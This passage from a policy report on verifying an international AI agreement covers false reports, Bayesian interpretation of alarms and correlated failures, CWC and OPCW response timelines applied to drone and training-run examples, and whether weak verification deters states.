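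False reports are another risk. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could encourage employees to invent accusations, and suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report. A rival government could also invent an accusation to gain access to a sensitive site. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States publicly relied on an Iraqi defector's claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The defector, code-named Curveball, later admitted making up the claims.

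Inspectors would still need intelligence from governments. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would rely mainly on its parties for key intelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would be expected to keep their own verification efforts to back up the treaty organisation's. An inspectorate that receives a tip should therefore ask where it came from and look for evidence from a different source.

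### How much an alarm should change a government's mind

Suppose governments think there is a 5% chance that a state has secretly changed a setting. They have a method that detects 90% of violations but raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where the state is complying. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 are violations, and the method detects 45 of them. It also raises about 47 false alarms among the other 950. After one alarm, the chance of a violation is only about 49%.

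The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance of a violation divided by the chance of compliance:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The initial odds of a violation are 1 to 19, and each alarm multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. If a second, independent method with the same error rates also sounds an alarm, the chance of a violation rises to about 94%.

A second alarm adds less evidence when both methods can fail for the same reason. Suppose one method reads the chip's signed report and the other reads a power sensor, but both depend on the same chip's clock. In 4% of compliant cases, a faulty clock sets off both alarms. Each method's overall false alarm rate is still 5%, but about 38 of the 950 compliant cases trigger both alarms, compared with two or three if the methods were independent. If both alarms also go off in 40 or 41 of the 50 violations,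 two alarms mean only a 52% chance of a violation, barely more than after one alarm.

A shared weakness can also hide violations. Two independent methods that each miss 10% of violations would together miss 1%. But if a chip's owner can deceive both methods by tampering with that chip, the two together might still miss 10%. Inspectors should therefore look for evidence that fails for different reasons, such as a chip's report and an employee's testimony.

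The IAEA already combines evidence this way, comparing a state's own reports with inspection data and other information, including news articles and tips from other states (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). It reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year, which would be useful for checking a chip inventory but far too slow for detecting a software change in time to respond.

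Even with identical evidence, governments may disagree because they start with different suspicions:

| Chance of a violation before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 5% | 49% | 94% |
| 30% | 89% | 99% |

A state's ally might initially put the probability that the state is violating the agreement at 1%, while its rival puts it at 30%. After one alarm, the ally could reasonably ask for more evidence while the rival prepared sanctions. Panda (2026) explains in *Trust, but P(verify)* that governments find worst-case scenarios harder to dismiss when a technology could have grave consequences.

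How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. Daley writes that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley warns that seeking greater assurance can expose more secrets. Protecting those secrets leaves doubts, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance.

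### From a suspicion to a response

An alarm leads first to an investigation and then to a judgment about compliance. Trapp explains that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors establish facts, but judging compliance is a political process in which the Executive Council plays a central role. The inspectors first have to turn the legal question into technical ones. For a drone fleet, they might ask whether the installed software matches an approved hash and whether the release circuit is intact. The council would then decide whether the findings amounted to a violation or, for example, a badly managed update.

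The convention's deadlines show how long the early stages could take. The table applies them to the earlier drone example, with 500 conversions a day and a breakout time of four days.

| Step | Longest time allowed | What the owner could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a request for clarification | 10 days | Convert all 2,000 drones and restore them |
| Admit inspectors after notice of a challenge inspection | About 5 days | Restore the whole fleet |
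| Inspect the site | 3.5 days | Restore 1,750 drones, if technicians can still reach them |
| Finish the inspectors' report | 30 days | Convert and restore the fleet three times |

Together, these steps could take about seven weeks, or twelve times the breakout time. A state could skip the request for clarification and immediately demand an inspection, but the wait for access alone could exceed four days.

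The same timetable would work better for a large training run. If suspicion arose on day 60 of the 289-day run in the earlier example, the report would be ready by about day 109, leaving 180 days to respond. A run that took only 29 days would end before the report was ready.

The political stages can take much longer. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council considered its investigators' conclusion that Syrian forces were probably responsible for chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the conclusion as the secretariat's first formal accusation that a party had used chemical weapons. The members took away Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks, according to EUNPDC's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons*. Trapp writes that geopolitical interests had polarised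 the organisation's decision-making bodies.

An AI agreement could shorten this process by settling some responses in advance. Daley suggests that the parties agree on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful steps for ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the owner turn off its data centres while they investigate. At $2 an hour per chip, shutting down 10,000 chips would cost about $480,000 a day, so the agreement might compensate owners for false alarms.

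For drones in peacetime, the equivalent would be putting the suspect fleet into sealed storage. If missing reports raised an alarm after one day and the owner had another day to seal the drones, the owner could convert at most 1,000. An army at war would probably refuse, but the other side would at least learn of the refusal before the whole fleet was ready.

The parties could also match their response to the strength of the evidence. A 49% chance of a violation may justify a temporary pause or extra inspections, which are easy to reverse. Sanctions or withdrawal from the treaty should require stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that detecting a violation a few hours sooner may not help much if governments then spend days deciding what to do.

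### Whether weak verification deters or misleads

Even a method that often misses violations can deter them if a state would lose enough by being caught. Suppose a state would gain one unit of benefit from an undetected violation and lose five from a detected one. It does better to comply if the chance of detection is above about 17%. But if the violation could win a war and was worth 20 units, the chance would have to exceed 80%. Weak verification is therefore more likely to deter minor violations than to deter a surprise attack.

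Wan and colleagues argue that a treaty can damage the reputations of even those countries that stay outside it. Their example is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed after negotiators left a forum where any country could block agreement. Russia and Ukraine, which have not joined, have still used cluster munitions. These weapons also leave visible fragments and unexploded bomblets, whereas a changed software setting may leave no physical evidence that journalists could photograph.

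Starting with weak verification may also make stronger verification possible later. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones and had no known major failures. The weaker ones did fail, as in Iraq, where inspections of declared sites gave other governments false assurance.

Overestimating a method can create false assurance. If a method detects 90% of violations, the absence of an alarm lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 5% to about 0.6%. If it actually detects only 20%, with the same false alarm rate, the chance is still 4.2%, about seven times higher. Baker warns that weak verification can also encourage cheating, because a government that doubts it would catch a rival cheating may cheat first.

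The danger is greatest when the violator knows about a weakness and the other parties don't. One safeguard is to stage secret violations with the owner's cooperation and measure how often inspectors detect them. If inspectors found only four of 20 altered drones, other governments would know not to treat a clean report as strong evidence of compliance.
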